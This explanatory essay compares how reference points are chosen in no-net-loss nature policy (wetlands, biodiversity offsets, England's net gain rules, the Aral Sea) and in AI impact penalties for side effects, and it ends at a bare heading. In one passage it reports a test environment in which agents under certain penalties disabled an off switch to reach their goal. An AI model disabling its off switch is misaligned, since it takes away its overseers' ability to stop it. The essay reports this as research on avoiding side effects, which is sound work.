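# Choosing the baseline in no-net-loss nature goals and in AI impact measures

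## What "no net loss" and "low impact" are measured against

"No net loss" is an environmental policy goal that allows people to destroy wetland, forest or other habitat if equivalent gains elsewhere make up for it. Governments write this goal into laws and building permits. "Low impact" is a goal in AI research that a system should do its assigned task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. Researchers add this goal to the formula that scores the system's behaviour, as an impact penalty. Neither goal has a definite meaning until someone picks a reference point, the state of affairs to compare an outcome with when deciding whether there was a loss, a gain or an impact. The possible reference points are similar in the two fields.

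### The wetlands pledge

The phrase "no net loss" entered politics through American wetlands policy. In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped a permit for a Massachusetts shopping mall that would have destroyed 39 acres of wetland. The debate that followed led the agency to ask a think tank, the Conservation Foundation, to look for common ground between developers and environmentalists, as Wittenberg recounts in *How George H.W. Bush (eventually) rescued U.S. wetlands* (2018). In the summer of 1987 the foundation convened a forum led by Thomas Kean, the Republican governor of New Jersey. The forum's members included environmental groups and the oil, timber and agriculture industries, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Wetlands* (1988). A year later its conclusions leaked to both presidential campaigns, and George H. W. Bush, then vice-president, adopted the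 main one. Over the Labor Day weekend of 1988 he promised a national goal of "no net loss of wetlands", when the country was losing about half a million acres a year.

The word "net" was a compromise because it allowed wetlands to be destroyed if others replaced them. During the campaign, Bush had also declared that all existing wetlands should be preserved, however small, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Offers New Wetlands Policy; Critics Assail It*. As president, he instead asked for wetlands that gave way to farming or development to be "replaced or expanded elsewhere", in a June 1989 speech to the conservation group Ducks Unlimited (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989). That December, the Los Angeles Times' *Bills to Aid Waterfowl, Everglades Signed* reported that he did not favour a ban on projects that destroy wetlands and wanted an equal acreage restored instead.

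Whether the pledge was met depended on which land counted as wetland, and that was disputed. In 1991 the administration proposed a new manual that required land to hold standing water for more of the year to qualify. Environmentalists calculated that millions of acres would lose federal protection, and they accused the administration of reaching no net loss by redefining wetlands. Critics claimed the manual would have excluded a large part of the Everglades, which LaJuana Wilcher, who ran the EPA's water office under Bush, denies. The Clinton administration withdrew the proposal. Wittenberg also reports a slight net gain in wetlands between 1996 and 2004, the first the federal inventory had recorded. The inventory measures acreage, so it doesn't show whether the new wetlands absorb floods or shelter wildlife as well as the old ones did.

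### Avoid, minimise, restore, offset

A more durable product of those years was an order of steps. Early in 1990 the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers, which oversees development in wetlands, agreed on a policy to carry out the pledge, as the Oil & Gas Journal reported in *Watching Washington Wetlands Policy* (1990). Developers would first try to avoid damage, then minimise it, and only then make up for what remained. (By Wilcher's account, years of quarrelling between the two agencies ended over a bottle of bourbon.)

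Conservationists call the full sequence the mitigation hierarchy, which Maron, von Hase and colleagues set out in four steps in *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future* (2025). A developer avoids what harm it can, minimises what it cannot avoid, restores the site after temporary damage, and offsets whatever is left. A biodiversity offset is an action that benefits nature in one place to compensate for ecologically equivalent damage in another. To be equivalent, the gain must reach the same species or ecosystem that the project harmed, be at least as large as the loss, and last as long, which often means forever. Research and monitoring do not count as offsets, and neither does captive breeding on its own.

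Some offsets restore degraded land, for example by removing the drains from a former wetland. Others protect existing habitat, and their claimed gain is an averted loss, meaning nature that would otherwise have disappeared. An averted loss is defined by comparison with a future that nobody will observe, so anyone who claims one has chosen a reference point, knowingly or not.

Developers can do the work themselves, pay into a fund, or buy credits from someone who has restored or protected land for the purpose. The credit system grew out of wetland banking, an idea from the early 1980s. Wetland banking gained widespread federal interest only later in the decade, under George H. W. Bush, according to a short history by the US Army Corps of Engineers' Institute for Water Resources, *National Wetlands Mitigation Banking Study*.

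The laws behind "no net loss" are older than the phrase. Maron and colleagues' 2025 review traces them to American statutes of the early 1970s, including the Clean Water Act of 1972, and to a French nature protection law of 1976. India required developers to plant compensatory forest from 1980. After 1988 the goal spread well beyond wetlands and the United States, partly through lenders. The International Finance Corporation attached such requirements to project finance in 2012, and the World Bank did the same in 2016. Based on a 2019 inventory, at least 37 countries have laws that require or enable offsets for some types of damage, and more than 100 have some provision for them, including voluntary schemes. The OECD finds the policies inconsistent across countries and sectors, and the 2025 review concludes that offsets often fall short of no net loss even where the law requires it.

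### Side effects and the impact penalty

AI researchers reached a similar problem through a much smaller example, a robot in a room with a vase. The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent (the system that makes the choices) learns by trial and error to collect reward. A state describes everything that matters about the world at a given time step. At each step, the agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number that the designer's formula assigns to the result. Over many attempts, the agent learns to choose the actions that bring the largest total reward, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

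In a toy world, doing nothing can be one of the defined actions, and researchers call it the no-op. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who works on side effects, pointed out on the podcast AXRP that doing nothing has no such clear definition in the real world.

Now suppose the agent is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, and a vase stands on the straight path. Knocking the vase over loses no reward and going round it takes longer, so the agent breaks the vase. Krakovna defines a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. The broken vase fits this definition because the agent could have gone round it. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract reward for breaking it, but the agent might also scratch furniture or bump into people. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for such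 problems, starts from the view that agents need a general heuristic against side effects, since designers cannot be expected to list every one.

One such heuristic is to charge the agent for change itself. Amodei and colleagues discussed it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), on the ground that side effects probably do more harm than good on average. They disturb a state of affairs that may reflect human preferences; people have, after all, arranged the room to suit themselves. A formula that covers most of the later proposals comes from Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

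R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, s′_t)

Here s_t is the actual state of the world at time t, s′_t is the reference state, and the function d measures how far apart they are. R_spec is the reward that the designer specified. The number λ (lambda), which is zero or more, sets how heavily impact counts against reward. The agent ignores its impact if λ is zero, and will abandon the task rather than disturb anything if λ is very high.

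Suppose the task is worth 10 if the agent takes the straight path, which breaks a vase, and 9 if it takes the slower way round. The broken vase counts once, as a deviation of 4. With λ at 0.1, the straight path scores 10 − 0.4 = 9.6, so the agent still takes it. With λ at 0.5, the straight path scores only 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent goes round. The two paths score the same when λ is 0.25.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna and colleagues, 2018) pairs the vase example with one in which an agent must break eggs to make an omelette. If the omelette is worth 10, having no omelette is worth 0, and the broken eggs also count as 4, the agent gives up cooking only when λ exceeds 2.5. Any λ between 0.25 and 2.5 therefore saves the vase and still produces the omelette, whereas a flat ban on breaking things would save the vase but prevent the omelette.

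Much of the research concerns the deviation measure, d. Krakovna's own measure, relative reachability, counts how many of the states the agent could reach from the reference state are harder or impossible to reach from the actual state. Breaking a vase, for example, makes every state with the vase intact unreachable. But even a good d gives a bad result if the reference state, s′_t, is badly chosen. If a child was about to knock the vase over and the designer uses the resulting mess as the reference state, the agent can break the vase without penalty.

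### Compared with what?

Writers in both fields have asked what the comparison is against, in almost the same words. In *The many meanings of no net loss in environmental policy*, Maron, Brownlie and colleagues (2018) ask "no net loss compared to what?" and call "no net loss" meaningless in isolation. Krakovna, explaining relative reachability on AXRP, said the approach raises the question of "what is it exactly we were comparing with".

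Policymakers have often left the baseline unspecified. Maron and colleagues' 2018 paper lists eleven policies, chosen to illustrate the range, that deal with damage from particular projects. Four of them specify no reference point. Colombia's, for example, asks for no net loss "when compared to the base line" but does not say which baseline. A programmer has to choose one, because the penalty cannot be computed until s′_t has a value. *AI Safety Gridworlds* noted in 2017 that most approaches used a world in which the agent does nothing as the baseline.

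Four kinds of baseline recur across the two fields. A fixed baseline is the state measured at a given date, such as forest area in 2020 or the state of a room when the agent starts its task. A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the action being judged, such as a mine or a robot's errand. The baseline can also move forward over time, so that each new comparison starts from a more recent state of the world. Finally, people can first decide what state they want and count any shortfall as loss.

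Searches of both literatures found no published work that compares these baselines, so the comparison here is new and specialists have not yet tested it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) comes closest. It proposes judging an environmental use of AI against the same activity, over the same period, without the AI system. This is a counterfactual baseline for AI's own footprint, and it does not address how an agent should weigh its impact.

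The two goals serve different purposes, which limits the analogy between them. A national goal of no net loss concerns an outcome, the condition of the country's wetlands, regardless of who drained them. It can fail even when every developer obeys the rules, because climate change, invasive species and unregulated land use keep reducing the total. An impact penalty restrains only one agent, which can behave as its designers hoped even if the cat breaks the vase.

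However, some conservation rules resemble AI impact measures. Maron and colleagues (2018) distinguish overarching goals, which apply to every loss in a jurisdiction, from rules that require a developer to counterbalance only the losses its own project causes. An offset rule for a single mine is in this respect closer to an impact penalty than to the national goal it supposedly serves.

The two fields also view the status quo differently. The impact penalty is based on the hope that the world is already roughly as people want it, so any large change is suspect. Bush made his pledge because wetlands were steadily disappearing in the ordinary course of events. A baseline that follows the ordinary course of events may do little harm in a tidy room, but under such a baseline, the disappearance of half a million acres of American wetlands a year in 1988 would not have counted as a loss.

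## How one outcome becomes a loss, a balance or a gain

Suppose a region holds 1,000 habitat units in 2020, where a unit is an agreed mix of area and quality. A developer clears 100 of them at once to open a mine. Elsewhere in the region, farming, fire and weeds, which no permit regulates, would remove another 10 units a year for the next ten years. Each year, as an offset, the developer protects threatened land, which averts 6 of those 10 units of loss, and restores 4 units of degraded land.

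The clearing leaves 900 units. The region then loses 4 units and gains 4 each year, so it still has 900 at the halfway mark in 2025 and at the end in 2030. All figures here are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. The table compares the 900 units with five reference points on both dates.

| Reference point | Units in 2025 | Result in 2025 | Units in 2030 | Result in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state in 2020 (fixed baseline) | 1,000 | −100 | 1,000 | −100 |
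| Neither mine nor offset (no-development counterfactual) | 950 | −50 | 900 | 0 |
| The mine without its offset | 850 | +50 | 800 | +100 |
| The state five years earlier (shifting baseline) | 1,000 | −100 | 900 | 0 |
| A target of 1,100 units (desired state) | 1,100 | −200 | 1,100 | −200 |

In 2030, the mine's opponents can report a loss of 100 units, the regulator can report a balance, and the developer can report a gain of 100, all with correct arithmetic.

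The gain of 100 counts only what the offset achieved, which was 60 units of loss averted and 40 units restored. Any offset that achieved anything would score above zero on that row. The balance on the row above depends on the region's decline. Without the mine, the region would have fallen to 900 units by 2030, and with the mine and its offset it reaches the same figure sooner. Simmonds et al. (2019) call this "relative" no net loss and object that it entrenches the decline. "Absolute" no net loss would mean 1,000 units in 2030, which would require the developer to restore 14 units a year instead of 4, for a total gain of 200 units, twice what it destroyed.

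Some governments ask for slightly more than a balance. South Australia's scheme aims for benefits 10% greater than the damage, in the hope of preventing a long-term decline, according to Pannell Discussions' *Environmental offsets 5 setting the baseline* (2025). In the invented region, that rule would require gains of 110 units and leave a stock of 910, which is a gain of 10 against the no-development counterfactual and a loss of 90 against 2020. A 10% bonus can stop a decline only if the decline is slow compared with the amount of development.

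The result also depends on the date of the check. In 2025, halfway through, the region is 50 units short of the no-development counterfactual, because the mine took its 100 units in one go and the offset builds up by 10 a year. An inspector would find a net loss then, but none in 2030. With the shifting baseline, the loss also disappears between those dates, but only because the clearing no longer falls within the period of comparison, since no habitat has come back in those five years.

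The boundary of the area also affects the result. Suppose the regulator counts only the mine and the offset land, and the 4 units of loss that the offset fails to avert each year fall on other land. Compared with 2020, these sites have a net loss of 60 units, with 100 cleared and 40 restored. The region as a whole has lost 100, because another 40 units were lost on land the regulator didn't count.

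### The developer as an agent

The same region can serve as a toy environment for an impact penalty. The developer is the agent, the habitat stock is the state, and the deviation measure is the plain difference in habitat units. Clearing the land is the first step, and ten yearly steps follow. In this example, the developer has to renew the protection every year, and the region would lose the full 10 units in a year when the developer did nothing.

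With a starting-state baseline, the penalty in 2030 is 100, the difference between 1,000 units and 900. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes the initial inaction baseline as the world in which the agent has never acted. That world also has 900 units in 2030, so the penalty is 0. These penalties match the first two rows of the table, without the signs.

The stepwise inaction baseline is harder to match to a conservation rule, because the reference point changes with every action. The reference point is the stock the region would have had if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Without the clearing, the stock would have been 1,000 units instead of 900, so the deviation is 100. In each later year, the stock is 900 and would have been 890 without that year's protection and restoration, so the deviation is an improvement of 10.

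Whether improvements count depends on a separate choice, the deviation measure. Relative reachability counts only decreases. Attainable utility, a related measure that compares how well the agent could pursue a range of arbitrary goals, counts changes in both directions. The stepwise penalties add up to 100 for the clearing if only losses count, and to 200 if every deviation counts, because the ten years of repair add another 100.

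*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives evidence both for counting only decreases and for counting all differences from the baseline. In one test environment, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents under the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties disabled the switch when only decreases counted and left it alone when all differences did. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that counting all differences can hinder an agent from making desirable changes, which would usually include restoring habitat.

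The formula applies a penalty at every step, and the 100 and the 0 for 2030 are only the last of these. The next table gives the undiscounted total of all eleven penalties for a developer who runs the offset and for one who clears the land and then does nothing.

| Baseline | Penalty in 2030, with offset | Total, with offset | Total, without offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | 1,100 | 1,650 |
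| Initial inaction | 0 | 550 | 1,100 |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stepwise inaction, every deviation | 10 | 200 | 100 |

Running the offset lowers the agent's penalty by 550 under either of the first two baselines. Under the stepwise baseline, it leaves the penalty unchanged if only losses count and raises it by 100 if every deviation counts. An agent with that last penalty would clear the land and then let the region decline, unless its task reward for the repair outweighed the added penalty.

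If the developer had stayed idle for ten years and cleared nothing, the region would still have fallen to 900 units in 2030. The starting-state penalty that year would be 100, the same as for the developer who opened a mine and compensated for it. Over the eleven steps, the idle developer's penalties would total 550, all for changes it did not cause. Under the other baselines, its total penalty would be zero.

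### Three trends and three reference points

The invented region is in decline, and the results change if nature is stable or recovering. Bull, Gordon and colleagues (2014) modelled all three cases in *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions*. Their general model has no map and treats the region's biodiversity as a single quantity, B(t). B(t) starts at B₀, and the model runs for 100 years. A function T(t) describes background change, including the lingering effects of past human activity, such as invasive weeds. T stays at 1 in a stable region and follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve downward in a declining region or upward in a recovering one.

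Development removes habitat at a constant rate. For every unit it removes, the offset creates m units. Let D(t) be the total cleared so far, as a positive number (the paper treats development as a negative one). The three scenarios are then:

No development: B(t) = T(t) · B₀

Development only: B(t) = T(t) · [B₀ − D(t)]

Development with offsets: B(t) = T(t) · [B₀ − D(t)] + m · D(t)

The third line is a reconstruction from the paper's description in words. Its last term carries no T because Bull and colleagues assume that managers hold offset habitat at a constant level for ever, whatever happens around it. They also assume that offsets deliver at once, that the region has room for any amount of new habitat and, in the main runs, that m equals 1. These assumptions favour offsets, and Bull and colleagues accordingly present the results as the best outcomes that an offset scheme could achieve:

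| Background trend | Against the fixed baseline | Against no development | Against development only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Net loss | Net gain | Net gain |
| Stable | No net loss | No net loss | Net gain |
| Increasing | Net gain | Net loss | Net gain |

All nine entries follow from subtraction. With m at 1, the stock under development with offsets differs from each reference point by these amounts:

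Against the fixed baseline: −(1 − T) · (B₀ − D)

Against no development: (1 − T) · D

Against development only: D

In a declining region, T is below 1, so the first expression is negative and the second is positive. In a recovering region, T is above 1, and both change sign. In a stable region, both expressions are zero. The third expression is positive whenever there has been any clearing and offsetting, so every entry in the last column is the same.

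Suppose B₀ is 1,000 units of habitat, development clears 100, and the background trend removes a tenth of whatever habitat the offset does not cover. The 900 unmanaged units shrink to 810, the offset supplies 100, and the region ends with 910. That is 90 below the fixed baseline but 10 above the 900 that would have remained without development. The surplus arises because the cleared land would have declined to 90 units, while its replacement stays at 100. (In the region with the mine, all the unregulated losses fell outside the cleared site, so there was no surplus.) If nature is recovering by a tenth instead, the region ends with 1,090 units, which is 90 above the fixed baseline but 10 below the 1,100 it would have reached without development.

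A recovering region is therefore a poor place for offsets if the aim is to do as well as nature would have done alone. Bull and colleagues conclude that preventing development is better there. In their abstract they claim, slightly more strongly, that no net loss against the no-development counterfactual is achievable only where biodiversity is declining, but in their table, offsets in a stable region produce neither a net loss nor a net gain.

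The reference point also determines how much conservation a developer has to fund. Bull and colleagues point out that minimal effort counts as a net gain when the comparison is with development only. If the baseline is fixed and the region's habitat is declining, the developer has to produce more habitat than it destroys, which offsets part of a decline that others caused. If the habitat is recovering, the developer may be able to spend nothing on conservation and still achieve no net loss against the same baseline, because natural growth replaces what it destroys.

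### Net loss for a century, and no net loss at the end

Measured against the fixed baseline, offsets in a declining region produce a net loss over the course of the century but no net loss in its last year. The paper's table shows the result over the century, while the text describes the last year, when offsetting in all cases had "eventually resulted in NNL" (no net loss).

This follows from the expression for the fixed baseline. The shortfall is (1 − T) · (B₀ − D), the fraction lost to background decline multiplied by the habitat that development has not yet reached. At the start T is 1, so there is no shortfall. If by year 50 development has cleared half of an original 1,000 units and T has fallen to 0.6, the shortfall is 0.4 × 500, or 200 units, and the region has 800. Bull and colleagues set the rates so that development or offsets would cover all of the region's biodiversity within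 100 years. At that point D equals B₀, so the background trend has nothing left to act on and the shortfall is zero, however steep the decline was.

So the region regains its original total by turning entirely into development and managed offsets. Anyone who valued the habitat in the decades before then, or who valued the original grassland over its replacement, would have reason to reject the final balance. If a government ended the policy in year 50, the loss would remain. Reaching no net loss sooner requires a multiplier, m, greater than 1.

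The same feature affects what Bull and colleagues found about uncertainty. They separately varied the rate of decline and the value of m, which is below 1 when developers don't carry out their offsets in full. Different rates of decline gave different results early on, but these later converged. Different values of m gave results that kept diverging. Bull and colleagues infer that compliance may matter more than scientific knowledge of the ecosystem. But in the reconstructed equation the stock at year 100 is simply m · B₀, so by then only compliance, and not the rate of decline, affects the result. They acknowledge that this is partly due to their assumption that development or offsets eventually take in the whole region. The finding is a good reason to worry about compliance where development will spread that far, but a weaker reason where it won't.

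They also tried other shapes for the background trend and got qualitatively the same results. This fits the algebra, since the signs depend only on whether T is above or below 1. The shape can still change the size of the gain, and Buschke (2017) shows that it considerably affects whether offsets based on averted loss can reach no net loss. If the 100 units of unregulated loss in the invented region all fell in the last three years of the decade, protection would avert nothing for the first seven years, and the region would be further below the no-development counterfactual during that time.

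### Grassland west of Melbourne

Bull and colleagues then tested these results on a more realistic case, the expansion of Melbourne onto native grassland. This grassland deteriorates even where nobody builds on it, partly because invasive species spread through it. They adapted an existing simulation that starts from a satellite-based map of grassland condition, divided into real land parcels. Developers clear one parcel after another, and an offset follows each clearing. Under a rule taken from Victorian state law, the offset's area multiplied by its condition must be at least m times the cleared land's area multiplied by its condition.

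The simulation replaces three of the general model's generous assumptions with stricter ones: offset land improves gradually under management, it has a maximum condition, and the gains come after the damage. The rate at which unmanaged grassland declines comes from expert opinion. Condition fluctuates slightly at random and parcels are chosen at random, so Bull and colleagues ran each scenario 25 times and studied the average.

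Across the whole landscape, development with offsets ended in a net loss against the fixed baseline. It improved on the no-development scenario, as the general model had predicted for a declining region, but only after about 30 years. Until then, the grassland would have been in better condition without the development and offsets, so anyone who checked after a decade or two would have found a net loss against both reference points.

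They then counted only the parcels that developers had either cleared or turned into offsets. The policy now showed a net gain from about year 20, in the same simulated landscape and against the same kind of fixed baseline. The result reversed because the narrower count excluded the deteriorating grassland outside those parcels. A company reporting on its own sites and a minister reporting on the region could therefore publish opposite results from the same data. Bull and colleagues warn that when a developer promises no net loss without mentioning scale, people may reasonably expect it for the landscape.

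The narrower count includes only parcels that someone develops or manages as an offset. Without development there would be no such parcels, so Bull and colleagues could not calculate a no-development counterfactual at this scale.

### What the models assume away

Bull and colleagues used the Melbourne simulation to isolate the effect of the reference point, not to make a forecast, so a simplified landscape was enough. The signs in their table follow logically from the set-up and hold wherever it applies. The timings, such as the 30 years, depend on the growth and decline curves they used.

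Both models treat the no-development scenario as known. In practice someone has to estimate it, and a developer who overstates how much nature would have declined anyway can owe less. Both also reduce nature to a single score, so a gain in one kind of grassland can cancel a loss in another. Neither includes leakage, in which a strict policy pushes development and its damage into a neighbouring region. With enough leakage, a region could achieve no net loss within its own borders while the wider landscape lost as much as before.

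Full compliance is a large assumption near Melbourne. In 2010 the Victorian government committed to offsetting the loss of native vegetation in the city's growth areas with a 15,000-hectare grassland reserve by 2020. As of 2025 it had acquired 26% of the land, according to *Follow-up*, the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's outline of a planned audit. An earlier audit had found that the delay was reducing the land's ecological value and raising the cost of restoring it. This programme may not be the scheme in the simulation, but the delay is the kind of failure that an m below 1 represents, and the land has also deteriorated in the meantime.

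Bull and colleagues' general model assumes unlimited room for new habitat, which is just as doubtful. In *Local conditions and policy design*, Sonter, Simmonds and colleagues (2020) simulated 18 designs of compensation policy in parts of Australia, Brazil, Indonesia and Mozambique. They measured gains and losses in the extent of native vegetation against a counterfactual with neither the regulated development nor its compensation. This baseline is lenient in a declining region, and offsets beat it in the general model. In the four real landscapes, none of the 18 designs achieved no net loss, even though Sonter and colleagues assumed that everyone followed the rules.

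One reason was that the compensation ratios did not suit local conditions. For protection, Sonter and colleagues required four hectares for each hectare cleared. That ratio breaks even if a fifth of the land would have been lost anyway, because four of every five hectares then remain with or without the project. Actual background losses were lower. In the Brigalow Belt in Australia, where farmers clear a lot of land for cattle, protecting four hectares averted less than half a hectare of loss. For restoration, the researchers required two hectares for each hectare cleared and assumed that half of the work would succeed. This ratio breaks even only if none of the land would have regrown without help, and otherwise the result is a loss.

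Higher ratios would correct this in theory, but two of the regions did not have enough land. In East Kalimantan in Indonesia, mines and oil palm plantations would clear 6,311 square kilometres of forest, and offsetting this would require restoring 12,622 square kilometres, about twice the area available. In Cabo Delgado in Mozambique, protection would have needed a ratio of more than 60 to 1 under one of the designs. Sonter and colleagues conclude that once the room for compensation runs out, achieving no net loss requires stopping the damage itself.

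Their regional totals match the Melbourne result about scale. The policies reduced the overall loss of vegetation by less than 10% relative to the counterfactual in three of the four regions, and by 37% in the fourth, Cabo Delgado. Most of the clearing came from sectors that the policies did not regulate.

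## Measuring from a fixed date or starting state

A no-net-loss goal with a fixed baseline is met if there is at least as much nature now as there was on a stated date. The invented region had 1,000 habitat units in 2020 and 900 in 2030, so it lost 100, regardless of whether a mine, a fire or a farmer removed them.

When the baseline is a fixed date or starting state, people can measure both sides of the comparison. Surveyors can map a forest in 2020 and again in 2030, but they can't map the forest that would have stood there in 2030 if a road had not been built. In their 2025 review, Maron and colleagues report that the area of American wetland established as compensation fell short of the area lost by an average of 1,600 acres a year. Calculating that figure doesn't require assumptions about what would otherwise have happened to the wetlands, but, like the federal inventory, it covers only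 area.

A fixed baseline also fits the ordinary sense of "no loss". The same review describes a large mine in Madagascar that was on track to achieve no net loss of forest by protecting forest elsewhere. This was possible only because deforestation in the region was so fast. The forest still shrank by about as much as it would have without the mine, and someone who remembered the earlier forest would hardly call that no loss.

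With a fixed baseline, there is no forecast to dispute. A developer gains nothing by exaggerating a predicted decline, because only creating or improving habitat adds to the total, not protecting a forest that already stands. A requirement that the total end up higher than it started is called absolute net gain, and England and Australia's Northern Territory have adopted it. South Africa also requires absolute outcomes.

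Some evidence supports this restriction. According to Maron and colleagues, rigorous evaluations in New South Wales and Victoria found that offsets based on averted loss, which make up most of the system, delivered little or no additional gain. The evaluations did find some additional gain from offsets meant to increase vegetation cover from a low starting point.

### The year in the global goals

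In 2021, Locke and colleagues defined "nature positive", the best-known recent goal for nature, as halting and reversing the loss of nature by 2030, measured from a 2020 baseline. The definition now in wide use adds full recovery by 2050. The 2020 baseline therefore applies only to the 2030 target, and someone still has to decide what counts as full recovery.

Maron argues in *How to make offsets (aligned with) nature positive* that averted-loss offsets no longer qualify under a fixed baseline, because only absolute gains over time count. It follows that nobody may destroy nature that cannot be replaced. A developer who cleared an ancient woodland could once have offset the loss by protecting another that would otherwise have been cleared. Measured from a fixed baseline, this is a net loss of one woodland.

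The nature-positive goal is often mentioned together with the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which the parties to the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity adopted in December 2022. The framework also aims to halt and reverse biodiversity loss by 2030, but its four long-term goals have no baseline year. The first, for example, calls only for a substantial increase in the area of natural ecosystems by 2050.

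A companion decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Monitoring framework for the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2022), sets 2011–2020 as the reference period for countries' reporting, where they have data and unless otherwise indicated. Under the decision, baselines used to express an ambition or a desirable state should, where relevant, take account of historical trends, future scenarios and what is known of the natural state. The parties thus agreed on a period for measuring progress, but did not agree that the state of nature in that period was good enough.

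Using a ten-year average as the baseline can give a different result from using the last year of that period. Suppose a country had 1,000 units of habitat in 2011 and lost 10 a year, leaving 910 in 2020. The average for the decade is 955. If restoration brings the total to 930 by 2030, the country has gained 20 units since 2020 but is 25 short of the 2011–2020 average. It could truthfully call itself nature positive and, if it used the average, also report a loss under the convention's monitoring framework.

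In October 2026 the parties met in Yerevan for the first global review of the framework. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that they concluded they would miss the 2030 goal and its 23 targets unless they rapidly accelerated action. The review assessed progress against the 2022 goals, which still have no baseline year. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists harmful subsidies, support for developing countries and stronger monitoring among the priorities, but not a new reference period. One of the nearly 50 decisions the conference adopted could still have changed the reference period for an individual indicator.

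Under land degradation neutrality, a goal of the UN Convention to Combat Desertification, countries aim to keep the amount and quality of their productive land stable or increasing relative to a 2015 baseline. The baseline values come from data for 2000 to 2015, because a single wet or dry year can change how productive the land appears. Countries track land cover, productivity and soil carbon. A piece of land counts as degraded if any one of these gets worse, so a gain in soil carbon cannot offset a loss of plant cover on the same plot.

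Using a period of several years as the baseline reduces the effect of a bad year, but it doesn't help if nobody took measurements during that period. The biodiversity convention's 2022 decision listed several headline indicators that had no agreed method yet, including the area under restoration. For such an indicator, researchers have to reconstruct the state of nature in 2011–2020, and people can dispute a reconstruction much as they dispute a forecast.

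### England's baseline for each site

England's biodiversity net gain policy sets a separate baseline for each development site. Under Schedule 7A of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2021, the baseline is the value of the site's habitat, normally on the day the developer applies for planning permission. The developer must deliver at least 10% more than that value. If a field is worth 10 units and the finished housing estate has hedges and ponds worth 6, the developer needs another 5 units from habitat improvements elsewhere to reach 11.

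This rule alone would reward anyone who bulldozed the field before applying. If the owner first reduced it to 4 units, the developer would need only 4.4 units in total. The schedule therefore includes a second date, 30 January 2020. If someone has lowered a site's value since then through activities that lacked planning permission or another recognised permission, the baseline is the site's value just before those activities. The field's baseline is then 10 units again, and the developer needs 11.

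The second rule reintroduces a little counterfactual reasoning, because an official has to judge whether the activities left the habitat worse than it would otherwise have been. This question is much narrower than how a whole region would have fared over 30 years. Still, the rule shows how hard it is to hold anyone responsible for a loss without asking what caused it.

Maron and colleagues credit England's policymakers with learning from the failings of Australian schemes based on averted loss, and the government has since widened the policy. According to *Biodiversity net gain* (2026), guidance from the environment department, Defra, the 10% requirement has applied since 2 November 2026 to new applications for nationally significant infrastructure, such as major roads and power stations. The requirement does not apply below the low-water mark or to infrastructure that Parliament authorises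 by other routes, such as hybrid bills.

England therefore gets only some of the benefits of a fixed baseline. The policy covers sites developed under the regulated procedures, but not other land degraded by farming, pollution or neglect. Across the country, the baseline date also moves forward with each new application, so a meadow that deteriorates for ten years before anyone applies to build on it enters the calculation at its reduced value, unless the January 2020 rule covers the cause.

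### The Aral Sea in 1960 and in 2000

Even when everyone accepts a fixed baseline, the choice of year can change the size of the task several times over. The Aral Sea, between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, covered about 68,000 square kilometres in 1960. Soviet planners diverted its two rivers to irrigate cotton and other crops, and by 2000 it had shrunk to about 24,000 square kilometres. Today only about a tenth of the 1960 area remains.

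Restoring the sea to its 2000 extent would mean expanding it by about 17,000 square kilometres, compared with about 61,000 for its 1960 extent, which would also require returning far more of the river water that farms and towns now use. A government that had held the sea at its 2000 level could have claimed no net loss since 2000, even with 44,000 square kilometres of former seabed still dry.

Surveys can establish how large the sea was in either year, but not which year should be the baseline. One argument for 1960 is that it came just before the great diversion, so it separates the damage from what preceded it. One argument for 2000 is that people now depend on the irrigated land, and a modest target may achieve more than one that nobody will fund. A fixed baseline avoids disputes over forecasts, but people can still disagree about the date.

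A recent baseline year also requires less of countries that cleared their forests long ago than of those that still have them. With a 2020 baseline, a country that had already lost nine-tenths of its forest has to keep only the remaining tenth, while a country with all its forest intact has to keep all of it or restore as much as it clears.

### The world as the agent found it

The corresponding choice for an AI agent is the starting-state baseline. The reference state s′_t is s_0, the state of the world when the agent began, at every time step. The penalty at time t is then λ · d(s_t, s_0), so apart from its task, the agent does best by keeping the world in its starting state.

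Using the starting state has practical advantages much like those in conservation. The programmer can record s_0 once and needs no model of what would have happened without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, note that a starting-state baseline requires no computation. Estimating what would have happened without the agent takes more work in their test environment, a grid of cells that live, die and spread by simple rules, with some random growth. They run the grid with the agent inactive and sample 1,000 states, because no single state is the right comparison in a partly random world.

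The starting state may also contain useful information. Shah and colleagues (2019) assumed that the starting state already reflects what people want, and derived from this a reward for avoiding side effects. Other researchers have trained agents to return to their starting state so that they can safely retry a task.

If only the agent's actions change the environment, the starting state is also the state that inaction would have produced. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* includes a test in such an environment, where an agent has to push a box out of its way. If the agent takes the short route, it pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable. With a starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility as the deviation measure, the agent learned to take the longer route, while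 an agent with no penalty took the short one.

### Interference

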